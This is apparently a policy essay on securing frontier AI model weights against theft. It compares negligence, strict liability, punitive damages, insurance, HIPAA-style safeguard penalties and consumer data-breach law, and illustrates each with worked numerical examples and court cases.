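The negligence rule worked in the theft example because the developer knew that a court would accept its $250 million program as reasonable care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) examines what happens when a company does not know what a court will accept. Before this paper, economists had usually treated regulation and liability as substitutes, although drug makers and hazardous-waste handlers face both.

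In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) set aside bankruptcy and escape from suit, so that uncertainty about the legal standard is the only problem. The company chooses a level of precaution *x*, which costs *C*(*x*) and leaves expected accident losses of *A*(*x*). *R*(*x*) is the chance, as the company sees it, that a court will later judge *x* too low. The company minimizes

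*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*).

Uncertainty about the legal standard has two opposite effects on how much care a company takes. It makes preventing accidents less valuable to the company, which might have escaped liability for them anyway. But it also gives the company a reason to take extra precautions to improve its chances in court. If the company has only a rough idea of what courts will demand, the first effect dominates and it takes too little care. With a fairly good idea, it takes too much, because a small margin of extra care makes it nearly safe from liability.

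Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. Weight security is closer to genetic engineering, since courts have had almost no thefts to rule on. A minimum standard should then help, because it rules out the lowest levels of care that a company might have hoped a court would accept. The best minimum is lower than the ideal level of care, since the threat of liability pushes the company above the minimum. Where companies already take too much care, a minimum makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out that the argument needs another premise, which they consider mild.

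The two designs can reinforce each other. Take the developer facing $2 billion in effective damages, and suppose it puts the chance of a court finding it careless at 60% without the $250 million program and 40% with it. The program cuts its expected liability from $120 million to $16 million. With its own $80 million saving, the total benefit is $184 million, which is less than the program costs, so the developer declines. Now suppose a statute requires the program, and courts treat any developer without it as careless. Expected liability without the program rises to $200 million. The program is now worth $264 million to the developer, so it invests even if the statute carries no fine.

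Combining the designs may also help when damages cannot fully compensate victims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* argues that negligence liability alone falls short for this reason when victims die or suffer serious injury.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, worry more that unpredictable courts will discourage useful businesses, since companies that fear mistaken verdicts may not enter a market or try anything new. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore want compliance with a safety standard to reduce a company's liability, and sometimes remove it. Kolstad and colleagues rely on the liability that remains after compliance to push companies above the minimum. Which view suits frontier AI depends on whether too little security or too little development is the greater danger.

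### Developers' own interests and deliberate thieves

The worked example assumes that a theft costs the developer $1 billion. If a theft cost more than about $3.1 billion, the developer would buy the extra security even without a law. Developers voluntarily spend money to protect their weights, and Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026 partly for that purpose.

A developer's losses from the theft of a model depend on who steals it. A rival that sells access to the model could take many of the developer's customers, whereas an intelligence agency that uses it quietly might cost the developer nothing. A model also becomes less valuable to its developer once a successor replaces it, even if a thief could do just as much harm with it. Commercial interest therefore gives developers more reason to guard against competitors than against spies, and more reason to protect new models than old ones.

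Customers put little pressure on a developer to invest in security. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that when a company's own customers bear the risk, they consider it when deciding what to buy, which rewards safer companies. But the people harmed by a stolen model may never have bought anything from its developer.

Thieves, unlike accidents, also choose their targets. Suppose that when one developer improves its security, 80% of the thieves it stops steal equally dangerous weights from a competitor. The benefit to society then falls from $880 million to $176 million, less than the $250 million the improvement costs. A fully liable developer would still spend the money, because it is not liable for thefts from its competitor. A minimum standard for every developer would leave thieves fewer easy targets.

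Security often breaks another assumption of the economic models, which is that each additional precaution helps a little less than the one before. An attacker needs only one way in, so a developer might close nine routes to its weights and barely hinder a skilled state attacker, then become much safer by closing the tenth. This is how a mandatory list of controls could cost $250 million and cut the risk only to 8%. Under liability, the developer can look for a combination of controls that works, but it has little reason to try if it believes nothing affordable would stop the attacker.

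In that case, strict liability works mainly as a charge for possessing dangerous weights. After cutting its risk to 2%, the developer in the example still expects to pay $200 million a year for thefts. It might respond by keeping fewer copies or by not training the model. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for the harms of AI while much of the benefit goes to other people, so it may discourage valuable work. This objection is stronger against liability for releasing a useful model than against liability for careless storage, which benefits only a developer trying to save money.

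### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is a leading advocate of liability as the main way to govern AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that regulators must settle how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, whereas liability rises or falls with the harm that occurs.

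Weil adds that companies have little reason to exceed a regulatory requirement. Suppose the developer has met the required standard and could cut its risk from 2% to 1% for another $50 million a year. That would save society $110 million. A developer that faces only fines for missing controls would decline because it would save only $10 million itself, but a fully liable one would invest because it would save the whole $110 million.

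Weil prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding. They seldom ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the model.

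Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil proposes changing punitive damages, the sums that courts award on top of compensation. As Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Courts would therefore make a company pay for that risk earlier, when it is sued over a smaller, related harm.

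Suppose an employee steals weights from a poorly guarded server and sells them to criminals, who use the model to rob a bank's customers. The developer can pay for those losses, but the same poor security might have let terrorists obtain the model and do $900 billion of damage, which the developer could never pay for. If such a catastrophe happens once for every 100 smaller cases, a simple version of Weil's approach would add $9 billion to the damages in each smaller case, so that the developer pays for the catastrophe before it happens.

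Under this scheme, a near miss still leads to liability only if it injures someone. The bank's customers can sue, but nobody outside the company could sue if the developer caught the employee leaving the building, or if a state copied the weights and had not yet used them. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, links the punitive damages to cases where the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Two-person approval meets this condition because it would hinder an employee selling to terrorists as much as one selling to fraudsters.

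Weil acknowledges in replies to readers that the scheme would work poorly if developers expect few small incidents before a large one. This is a serious problem for weight theft, where the public record contains almost no incidents of any size. The lack of incidents also makes the right addition hard to calculate. If the catastrophe happened once for every 1,000 smaller cases instead of every 100, the addition should be $900 million instead of $9 billion, and a court would have no history from which to estimate the rate.

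Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. A developer could pay to have leaked copies of its model removed from public websites. That would prevent some frauds and the resulting lawsuits, but a state that had stolen the weights would still have its copy. Weil would therefore make the damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the catastrophe are connected, which courts would also have to estimate.

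Existing law is also an obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil also finds no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but that legislation is more likely to. Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Weil's punitive damages could make this worse, because a plaintiff could use a developer's own tests of how dangerous its model is to argue for a larger award.

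### Compulsory insurance

Another response to the judgment-proof problem is to require developers to carry insurance. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, propose this for escaped weights. A developer that released its weights, or failed to secure them against outsiders or its own staff, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe that followed, no matter who carried it out. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by deaths or economic damage, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. Developers would have to insure against this outcome-based liability, and going uninsured would carry severe criminal penalties, which are process-based.

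Weil also favors compulsory insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to provide coverage before training or deploying such a model. Weil sees this as a check on executives who underestimate the risk.

Whether insurance improves security depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose investigators trace every theft, but the developer can pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion in damage, so the law makes it insure the other $8 billion. An insurer that can verify whether the developer runs the $250 million program would charge $800 million a year without it and $160 million with it, ignoring overheads and profit. The program would then save the developer $640 million in premiums on top of the $240 million it already saves, which restores the full $880 million benefit, so the developer invests. An insurer that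 cannot tell whether the program exists has to charge the same premium either way. The developer would then save only $240 million by investing, less than the program costs, so it doesn't invest. The insurer expects this and charges $800 million.

Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, and shows that insurance can even reduce care if insurers cannot observe how careful the policyholder is. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim will lose everything if found liable, insured or not. A $30,000 premium leaves them only $170,000 to lose, so they have less reason to be careful. In such cases, requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may be better, although this can exclude small companies whose work is worth the risk.

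Supporters of insurance think insurers can observe a lot. A Cato Institute article argues that insurers sometimes regulate conduct better than governments do, because they have better information and compete with one another. Gopal and colleagues expect developers to hire the best outside evaluators to reduce their premiums. But Gopal and colleagues tie premiums mainly to a model's biological capabilities, which gives a developer a reason to avoid building a dangerous model but no reason to guard the model unless insurers also reward good security.

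Insurers would also have to set prices with almost no past thefts to learn from, and they might refuse to cover thefts by states unless the law required them to. No policy could cover the largest losses. Gopal and colleagues allow for a cap on liability, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, but any cap leaves a developer with no financial reason to prevent damage above it.

Insurance adds no incentive to prevent thefts that nobody traces, since insurers do not pay for them either. If investigators traced only one theft in five, the developer's savings on premiums and damages would both fall by four-fifths. Its total gain from the program would be $240 million, the same as without insurance, so it would again decline to spend the $250 million.

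## Penalties for missing safeguards: HIPAA and government contracts

US health care has had a process-based security rule since 2005. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, requires health plans, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle records for them to protect electronic patient records. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), can fine an organization for lacking a required safeguard even if no records have been exposed, though in practice it rarely investigates until after a breach.

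### Required and addressable safeguards

Under the Security Rule, an organization must first carry out a risk analysis to identify the threats to its electronic records and judge how serious each one is. When it then chooses safeguards, it must consider its size and complexity, its technical systems, the cost of each measure, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks, according to the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A village clinic can therefore comply with less extensive safeguards than a hospital chain. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is mostly management-based regulation, because the organization studies its own risks and plans its own protection.

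Some safeguards, such as risk analysis, are "required", and others, such as encryption, are "addressable". The Military Health System's *Info Paper Specifications Standards and Implementation* (2015) explains that an organization must assess whether an addressable safeguard is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If the organization decides against the safeguard, the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) requires it to document why and to adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. For its own health system, the Defense Department made all but three of the technical specifications required.

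A weight-security rule with addressable safeguards would give developers similar discretion. For example, a developer could skip an insider control and file an explanation that repeats Anthropic's reasoning for leaving sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3. An inspector who disagreed would have to show that the explanation was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the control is absent.

The size of a HIPAA penalty depends on how blameworthy the organization was. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) gives these amounts for each violation:

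| Culpability | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The organization did not know of the violation and could not reasonably have known | $145 | $73,011 |
| Reasonable cause, without willful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |

These amounts still apply because the White House budget office canceled the 2026 inflation increase in April, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Liability is strict, since an organization can owe a lowest-tier penalty for a gap it had no way of knowing about, and fault affects only the amount. HHS can count each day as a separate violation, but its published table caps the total for identical violations at $2,190,294 a year. A frontier developer that broke one such requirement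 all year would owe less than 1% of the cost of the $250 million security program in the earlier worked example.

### Investigations that begin with a breach

Organizations must report any breach affecting 500 or more people within 60 days of discovering it, and the Office for Civil Rights investigates every one. According to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024, the office opened 730 compliance reviews in 2024, and 665 of them (91%) followed a breach report. Of the 797 reviews it closed that year, 785 (98%) had begun with a breach report.

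Thirteen of the closed reviews ended in payments, totaling $8.8 million. The office's companion *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 12 of them as breach investigations. In the other, Heritage Valley Health System in Pennsylvania paid $950,000 after the office read media reports of a security incident there. None of the payments came from a review that began with a routine check.

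The office also acts on complaints, but few concern security. Of the 28,228 complaints it resolved in 2024, only 147 alleged a failure in the Security Rule's administrative safeguards. Others concerned matters such as access to records. One New Jersey care home paid $100,000 for taking months to give a man his mother's records.

After a breach, the office still has to find a violation. Bryan County Ambulance Authority in Oklahoma reported that a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment, had affected 14,273 people. The authority paid $90,000 to settle a finding that it had not done a proper risk analysis. The finding would have been valid without the attack, but nobody would have investigated. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced another settlement after a ransomware investigation, with the employee health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts.

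Most organizations that suffer a breach pay no penalty. Fewer than 2% of the reviews closed in 2024 ended in a payment. In 84%, the organization took corrective action, and in 6% the office found too little evidence of a violation. Payments can also take years. Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota reported a ransomware attack in July 2017 and settled for $500,000 in May 2024.

Audits could find gaps before anyone exploits them, and a 2009 law requires HHS to carry them out periodically. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) started none in 2024 because it lacked the money. Its audits in 2016 and 2017 had covered only 8 of 180 requirements, and it had done none since, according to Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches* reports that of 70 audited organizations with serious compliance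 problems, three received a further review. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* concluded that OCR's oversight of the audits had not been effective at improving cybersecurity and recommended that future audits cover physical and technical safeguards.

A process-based penalty is much weaker if the regulator waits for a breach before investigating. In the worked example, a $365 million fine with a 50% chance of detection was enough to justify the security program. Suppose instead that the regulator investigates only after someone discovers a theft. If the chance of a theft is 10% and one theft in five is discovered, the chance of a fine falls to 2%. The expected fine is then $7.3 million, and the developer does not buy the program.

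### The M.D. Anderson case

Even when HHS imposes a fine, a court may read the underlying rule narrowly. The leading example is *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 2012 a thief took an M.D. Anderson faculty member's laptop, which had no encryption or password and held data on 29,021 people. The same year a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive with data on more than 2,000 people, and in 2013 a visiting researcher lost another with data on nearly 3,600.

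M.D. Anderson reported all three incidents. HHS fined it $4,348,000: $1,348,000 for failing to encrypt patient data, and $1.5 million for each of two years in which it had "disclosed" data. M.D. Anderson lost two appeals within HHS and went to court. There the government conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000, and the court threw out the whole penalty.

The encryption rule required organizations to implement "a mechanism" to encrypt and decrypt patient data. Encryption is addressable, but M.D. Anderson had decided it was appropriate, so the dispute was over whether it had done enough. M.D. Anderson had a written policy requiring encryption on portable devices, gave employees an encryption tool, trained them to use it, and had a system for encrypting email. Judge Andrew Oldham held that these measures were a mechanism, even though three people had failed to use it.

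The regulation did not specify how well the mechanism had to work or how strictly an organization had to enforce it. Oldham imagined an organization that pays for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives, but a factory worker misses three and thieves steal them. Under HHS's reading, that organization would have violated the rule. Oldham wrote that HHS could propose a stricter rule if it wanted one. A lawyer quoted in *Lessons Learned from Overturned $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* thought the ruling would help organizations that had taken appropriate steps but could have done more.

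The second charge depended on the meaning of "disclosure", which HHS's regulations define as releasing, transferring, providing access to or divulging information outside the organization. An administrative judge at HHS had treated any loss of control over data as a release. Oldham replied that each of these verbs describes an act by the organization, so a theft from it is not a disclosure. Disclosure can still be accidental, as when an employee emails records to the wrong person. But someone outside the organization must receive the information, and HHS conceded that it could not prove anyone had.

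Oldham also objected to unequal treatment, because HHS had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after burglars stole an employee's unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. HHS had also applied the wrong cap. It had attributed the violations to reasonable cause rather than willful neglect, and for that tier Congress had capped penalties for identical violations at $100,000 a year, not $1.5 million. HHS had admitted this in 2019 and said it would use its discretion to follow the lower caps, but its 2026 table still lists the same cap for every tier.

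HHS's regulations also required it to consider whether a violation had caused physical, financial or reputational harm or had hindered anyone's health care, and HHS could not prove any of these. An organization can therefore violate HIPAA without harming anyone, but the absence of harm counts in its favor when HHS sets the fine.

### The same reasoning applied to weights

The decision interprets one agency's wording, and courts outside the Fifth Circuit need not follow it. But if a statute on model weights used similar wording, developers could make similar arguments. Suppose the statute requires "a mechanism for two-person approval". A developer installs one on its main servers, but a research team forgets a copy of the weights on another machine, and someone steals that copy. On Oldham's reasoning, the developer complied because it had a mechanism.

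A legislator could instead require two-person approval for every copy at all times. A single misconfigured machine would then put the developer in violation, however good the rest of its security was. Such a strict rule may be acceptable for frontier model weights, which are dangerous and easy to copy, but the statute would have to make that choice explicitly. The statute could also take a middle course, such as requiring regular searches for stray copies and setting a deadline for removing them.

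The ruling on disclosure shows why borrowing terms from privacy law is risky. A ban on "disclosing" or "releasing" weights might not cover theft at all. Even if it did, the government might have to prove that an outsider received the weights. Investigators who find only evidence of a large outgoing transfer may never learn where the data went, and an engineer who copies weights to a personal drive is not an outsider. Prohibiting developers from allowing unauthorized copying would avoid both problems.

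The statute should also avoid basing the fine mainly on harm done, because such a fine would be small or zero in Case A, where a control is missing and nothing happens. The regulator could instead base the fine on the danger the gap created, given what the model can do and how easily an attacker could have used the gap.

### Credit for good practice and a stricter rule

*OCR’s HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches Annual Report* (Lopez) describes a 2021 law that requires HHS to consider an organization's recognized security practices when it decides on penalties. The law gives less protection than a safe harbor, because HHS can consider those practices and still impose a fine. It is also a weak incentive to improve security, because so few organizations pay any penalty.

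In January 2025, HHS published a proposal to make the Security Rule more demanding. It would require encryption, multifactor authentication, malware protection and incident response plans. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the change as a radical shift from a flexible approach to a more rigid one.

Hospitals objected mainly to the cost. *HIPAA Security Rule 2026 Proposed Changes* reports that HHS received more than 4,000 comments and that a coalition of 57 hospitals and health systems asked it in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal. Small and rural providers were especially worried about paying for encryption and multifactor authentication. That concern hardly applies to frontier developers, which already spend enormous sums on training.

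The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow current authoritative recommendations. But it doesn't identify the authorities, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) from the EHR Association, a group of health-record software makers. This problem would be harder to avoid, because naming today's standard would make the rule clear but soon outdated, while referring to whatever standard prevails leaves companies to guess what an inspector will accept. The guesswork would be worse for model weights, since the SL5 standard is still a draft. A statute could name the body whose latest standard applies, though that would give the body considerable power over developers.

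In July 2026 the government reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) says the new date suggests that HHS still intends to finalize a rule. Encryption remains addressable until it does.

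### False claims by government contractors

Federal contractors can also be penalized for missing safeguards under the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money. A contractor that promises certain safeguards, fails to provide them and bills the government anyway may have made such a claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so employees have a financial reason to report violations.

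Two cybersecurity officials at Georgia Tech did this in July 2022. Their allegations concerned its Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Defense Department. The central allegation, described in Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025), was that the lab had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools. The officials also accused Georgia Tech of fabricating the security scores it had submitted to the department, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

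The government joined the suit in February 2024, and Georgia Tech's research arm settled in September 2025 for $875,000, less than many had expected and less than Pennsylvania State University's earlier $1.25 million settlement. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reports that Georgia Tech denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Mieczkowski and Suarez's *Government Contractors Face Rising Risk* (2025) points out that the government did not need a data breach to bring such a case.

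Illumina, a biotechnology company, paid much more, settling for $9.8 million. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes allegations that the company sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023, gave its product-security staff too little support, and falsely stated that its products met security standards. The allegations did not depend on whether anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities. A former Illumina director who brought the suit received $1.9 million of the settlement, according to TechNadu. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that Illumina disputed the accusations and said it had settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty.

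Because both cases settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or how much the missing security was worth. The settlements show that the government can collect money for security gaps without waiting for a breach, because insiders report them. But the False Claims Act punishes false claims, not poor security as such. If a contractor told the government that its lab had no antivirus software, and the government paid anyway, a case under the Act would be much harder to win.

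### From hospitals to AI developers

HIPAA covers far more organizations than the office that enforces it can inspect, whereas a regulator could visit every frontier developer each year if it had the funding. Congress ordered HIPAA audits, but the office still ran out of money for them. A statute on securing model weights could avoid this by charging developers for their inspections.

A regulator of frontier developers would need inspections more than HHS does, because it could not rely on breach reports to find cases. Organizations reported 663 large health-data breaches that occurred in 2024, while the public record contains almost no thefts of model weights. Ransomware attackers also announce themselves when they demand payment, whereas a spy who copies weights has strong reasons to stay hidden.

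The False Claims Act could already apply to a developer that sells to the government and lies about its security to get paid. It would not apply to a developer with no government contracts, or one whose contracts have no terms about protecting its weights. But legislators could copy the Act's reward for insiders without requiring a government contract, by giving employees a share of any fine that results from their report. Even before a theft, a developer's engineers are likely to know whether two-person approval is switched on.

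Such reports would need to stay confidential, since a public complaint about unprotected weights would alert thieves to the weakness. They would also need a much faster response than the False Claims Act usually brings. The Georgia Tech case took more than three years from complaint to settlement, and a thief could copy a model's weights in far less time. The regulator would therefore need the power to order a repair as soon as it confirmed a security gap, and to set the fine later.

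## Penalties after a breach: consumer data law

Consumer data law usually combines process-based and outcome-based liability. After a breach, customers or a regulator can bring a case, and whether the company pays depends on the quality of its security. HIPAA often works this way in practice because investigators wait for breaches, whereas some consumer laws require claimants to prove a breach as part of their case.

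The table compares a private suit under California's privacy statute, a damages claim under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

| Claim | Does it require a breach? | Who has to prove how good the security was? | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California private suit | Yes | The consumer | Not under the statute, but federal courts require an injury |
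| FTC unfairness case | No, though a breach usually prompts it | The FTC | Substantial injury must have happened or be likely |
| GDPR damages claim | In practice, yes | The company | Yes, but fear of misuse can be enough |

### Fixed damages for each consumer

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers sue a business whose failure to maintain reasonable security led to the theft of their personal information. The statute (reproduced by FindLaw) requires "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure", so an intrusion in which nobody takes or reveals any data is not enough. Alston & Bird (2019) observes that the rule largely codifies the negligence claims people were already bringing after breaches. IAPP's *US Data Privacy Litigation* (2025) notes that no other state's comprehensive privacy law allows private suits.

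The main change was that consumers no longer had to prove their losses. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) was the first US law to set damages for data security incidents in advance, originally at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident. The range has been $107 to $799 since January 2025 (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*). The state will adjust it for inflation again in January 2027, under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces. A consumer who lost more can claim the actual loss instead. To set the amount within the range, the court considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much the business is worth.

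If a thief steals the unencrypted records of one million Californians from a business with unreasonable security, fixed damages range from $107 million to $799 million. Suppose 10,000 of those people lose $2,000 each to fraud, for a total of $20 million, and the rest lose nothing. At the minimum rate, the business owes that $20 million plus $107 for each of the other 990,000 people, or about $126 million. Paying about six times the harm gives the business roughly the right incentive if plaintiffs prove their case after only one such breach in six, though the amount looks excessive for a single breach.

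For most kinds of data, California's statute applies only if the information was neither encrypted nor redacted, so a business that encrypts its records can avoid the statute's damages even if the rest of its security is poor. Some other states have broader safe harbors for businesses that follow a recognized security framework. California gives a business 30 days to cure a violation before a consumer can claim the fixed damages, but improving security after a breach does not count as a cure for that breach.

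California has since added a process-based duty to audit cybersecurity, which applies whether or not a business has had a breach. DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025) describes the new rules, under which the first businesses must certify their audits by April 2028.

### Notice and concrete injury

Consumers can sue over a breach only if they find out about it. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring businesses to tell them, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to pass one, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) surveys the 50 states and Washington, DC. It finds that 36 of the 51 also require a report to the attorney general or another state agency, but only 20 set a deadline in days for telling consumers. The others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

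California's new deadline for breach notices is 30 days from the discovery of the breach. *SB 446* (GovBuddy, 2025) allows more time if the police need it or if the business is still determining the extent of the breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse estimates that only about 10% of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day deadline. That estimate appears to count from the date of the breach, but the legal deadline runs from discovery, so the true share may be higher.

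A notification law penalizes a business for failing to report a breach, regardless of how good its security is. Even a business with terrible security complies if it reports promptly. Researchers have tried to measure whether the notices reduce identity theft, but the clearest legal effect of the notices is that people learn they may have a claim.

Many of those claims fail in federal court, because the US Constitution requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury even where a statute fixes the damages. The leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned a credit bureau that had put misleading alerts in people's files, warning that their names matched names on a government list of potential terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to third parties, but not for 6,332 whose alerts it had kept internal. Morrison Foerster's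 *No Injury, No Data Breach Claims?* quotes the Court as saying that the "mere risk of future harm" is not a concrete harm on its own. Hua (2026) warns that the decision may block many claims under privacy statutes, which often create new kinds of injury with no close historical counterpart.

The resulting distinctions can be fine, as in the Fourth Circuit's *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025). In 2022, hackers obtained the driver's license numbers of nearly 3 million people from the insurer. Two of the four named plaintiffs alleged that their numbers had appeared on the dark web. The court let them seek damages because this resembled the public disclosure of private information, a long-recognized wrong. It dismissed the claims of the other two, who knew only that the hackers had their numbers. The court also followed an earlier ruling that even a 33% chance of identity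 theft is too low to count as a substantial risk.

The Seventh Circuit had rejected an almost identical claim because it considered a license number neutral information rather than an embarrassing secret. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Elephant Insurance Company asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reports that the parties then settled and the Court dismissed the petition. Plaintiffs still lose when their evidence of injury is weak. Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good* describes a Michigan judge's permanent dismissal of a suit by patients who complained of more spam calls after a 2025 breach.

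These rulings can change the result in the example of one million records. If the thief never publishes the data, the 10,000 fraud victims can still recover their $20 million. But a federal court that follows the Fourth Circuit would probably dismiss the other 990,000 people's claims, which total about $106 million in fixed damages. State courts do not have to apply the same constitutional test, so some of those people might be able to sue there.

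### The FTC's reasonable-security duty

The FTC can bring a case without an injured customer as plaintiff. Federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in 2005 the agency began applying that ban to companies that had failed to protect consumer data from hackers. It developed a duty of reasonable security case by case, mostly through settlements. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

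The duty survived a major challenge in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card details as readable text. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", after the software's maker, Micros Systems.

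Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of the security the FTC expected. The court held that Wyndham was entitled to know only that a court might find its practices unfair, not which practices the FTC would accept. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the statute put companies on notice to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. Shavell's model of care uses a similar calculation. Kelley Drye, another law firm, sees some support in the ruling for action against a company whose poor security is likely to injure consumers but has not yet done so.

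The FTC tested that idea against LabMD, a medical laboratory. In 2005 a billing manager there installed file-sharing software that exposed a file containing the names, Social Security numbers and medical information of 9,300 people. According to the National Law Review, a security firm found the file and told LabMD about it, hoping to be hired. An administrative judge at the FTC held that the agency had to prove actual or likely substantial injury. The full Commission decided that this was the wrong test. Paul Hastings explains that the Commission reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely.

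The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order in 2018 without deciding whether that reasoning was right. It assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair, but objected that the order did not prohibit anything specific. According to Justia's summary of *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the order required LabMD to overhaul its security to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Hunton quotes the court as requiring "clarity and precision" in such orders. Precision matters because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and must instead obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it.

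Together, the rulings suggest that an agency can judge a company's past security by a general standard but must specify what the company has to do next. An agency with this power over weight security could find a developer's access controls unreasonable, then order the developer to start requiring two-person approval for every copy of the weights by a certain date.

### Is "reasonable security" knowable?

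Companies fighting the FTC have complained that nobody can tell what reasonable security means. Wyndham's lawyers called the standard "unknown (and unknowable)". In the LabMD case, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that businesses had no advance notice of what to do while technology was changing so quickly. McGeveran (2019), who had signed a brief opposing the Chamber's position, calls these claims "balderdash" in *The Duty of Data Security*.

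McGeveran compares fourteen frameworks that require companies to protect personal data. Seven come from formal law, such as state security regulations, and seven from private arrangements, such as industry standards, professional certifications and contracts. He finds that they converge on a standard that requires companies to match their precautions to their risks, run an organized compliance program, build certain protections into their systems, and avoid practices that security professionals already recognize as bad. Equifax, for example, suffered a breach affecting 143 million people after failing to install a patch that had been available for two months.

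McGeveran prefers a standard that can adjust to a company's size, its risks and new technology, while critics want detailed rules that a company can follow step by step. He points out that the law has borrowed standards from industry since the merchant courts of the Middle Ages, and that a duty can be clear even if fulfilling it takes expertise. He leaves enforcement aside but acknowledges that companies underinvest in security and that regulators may need to monitor them continuously instead of waiting for failures.

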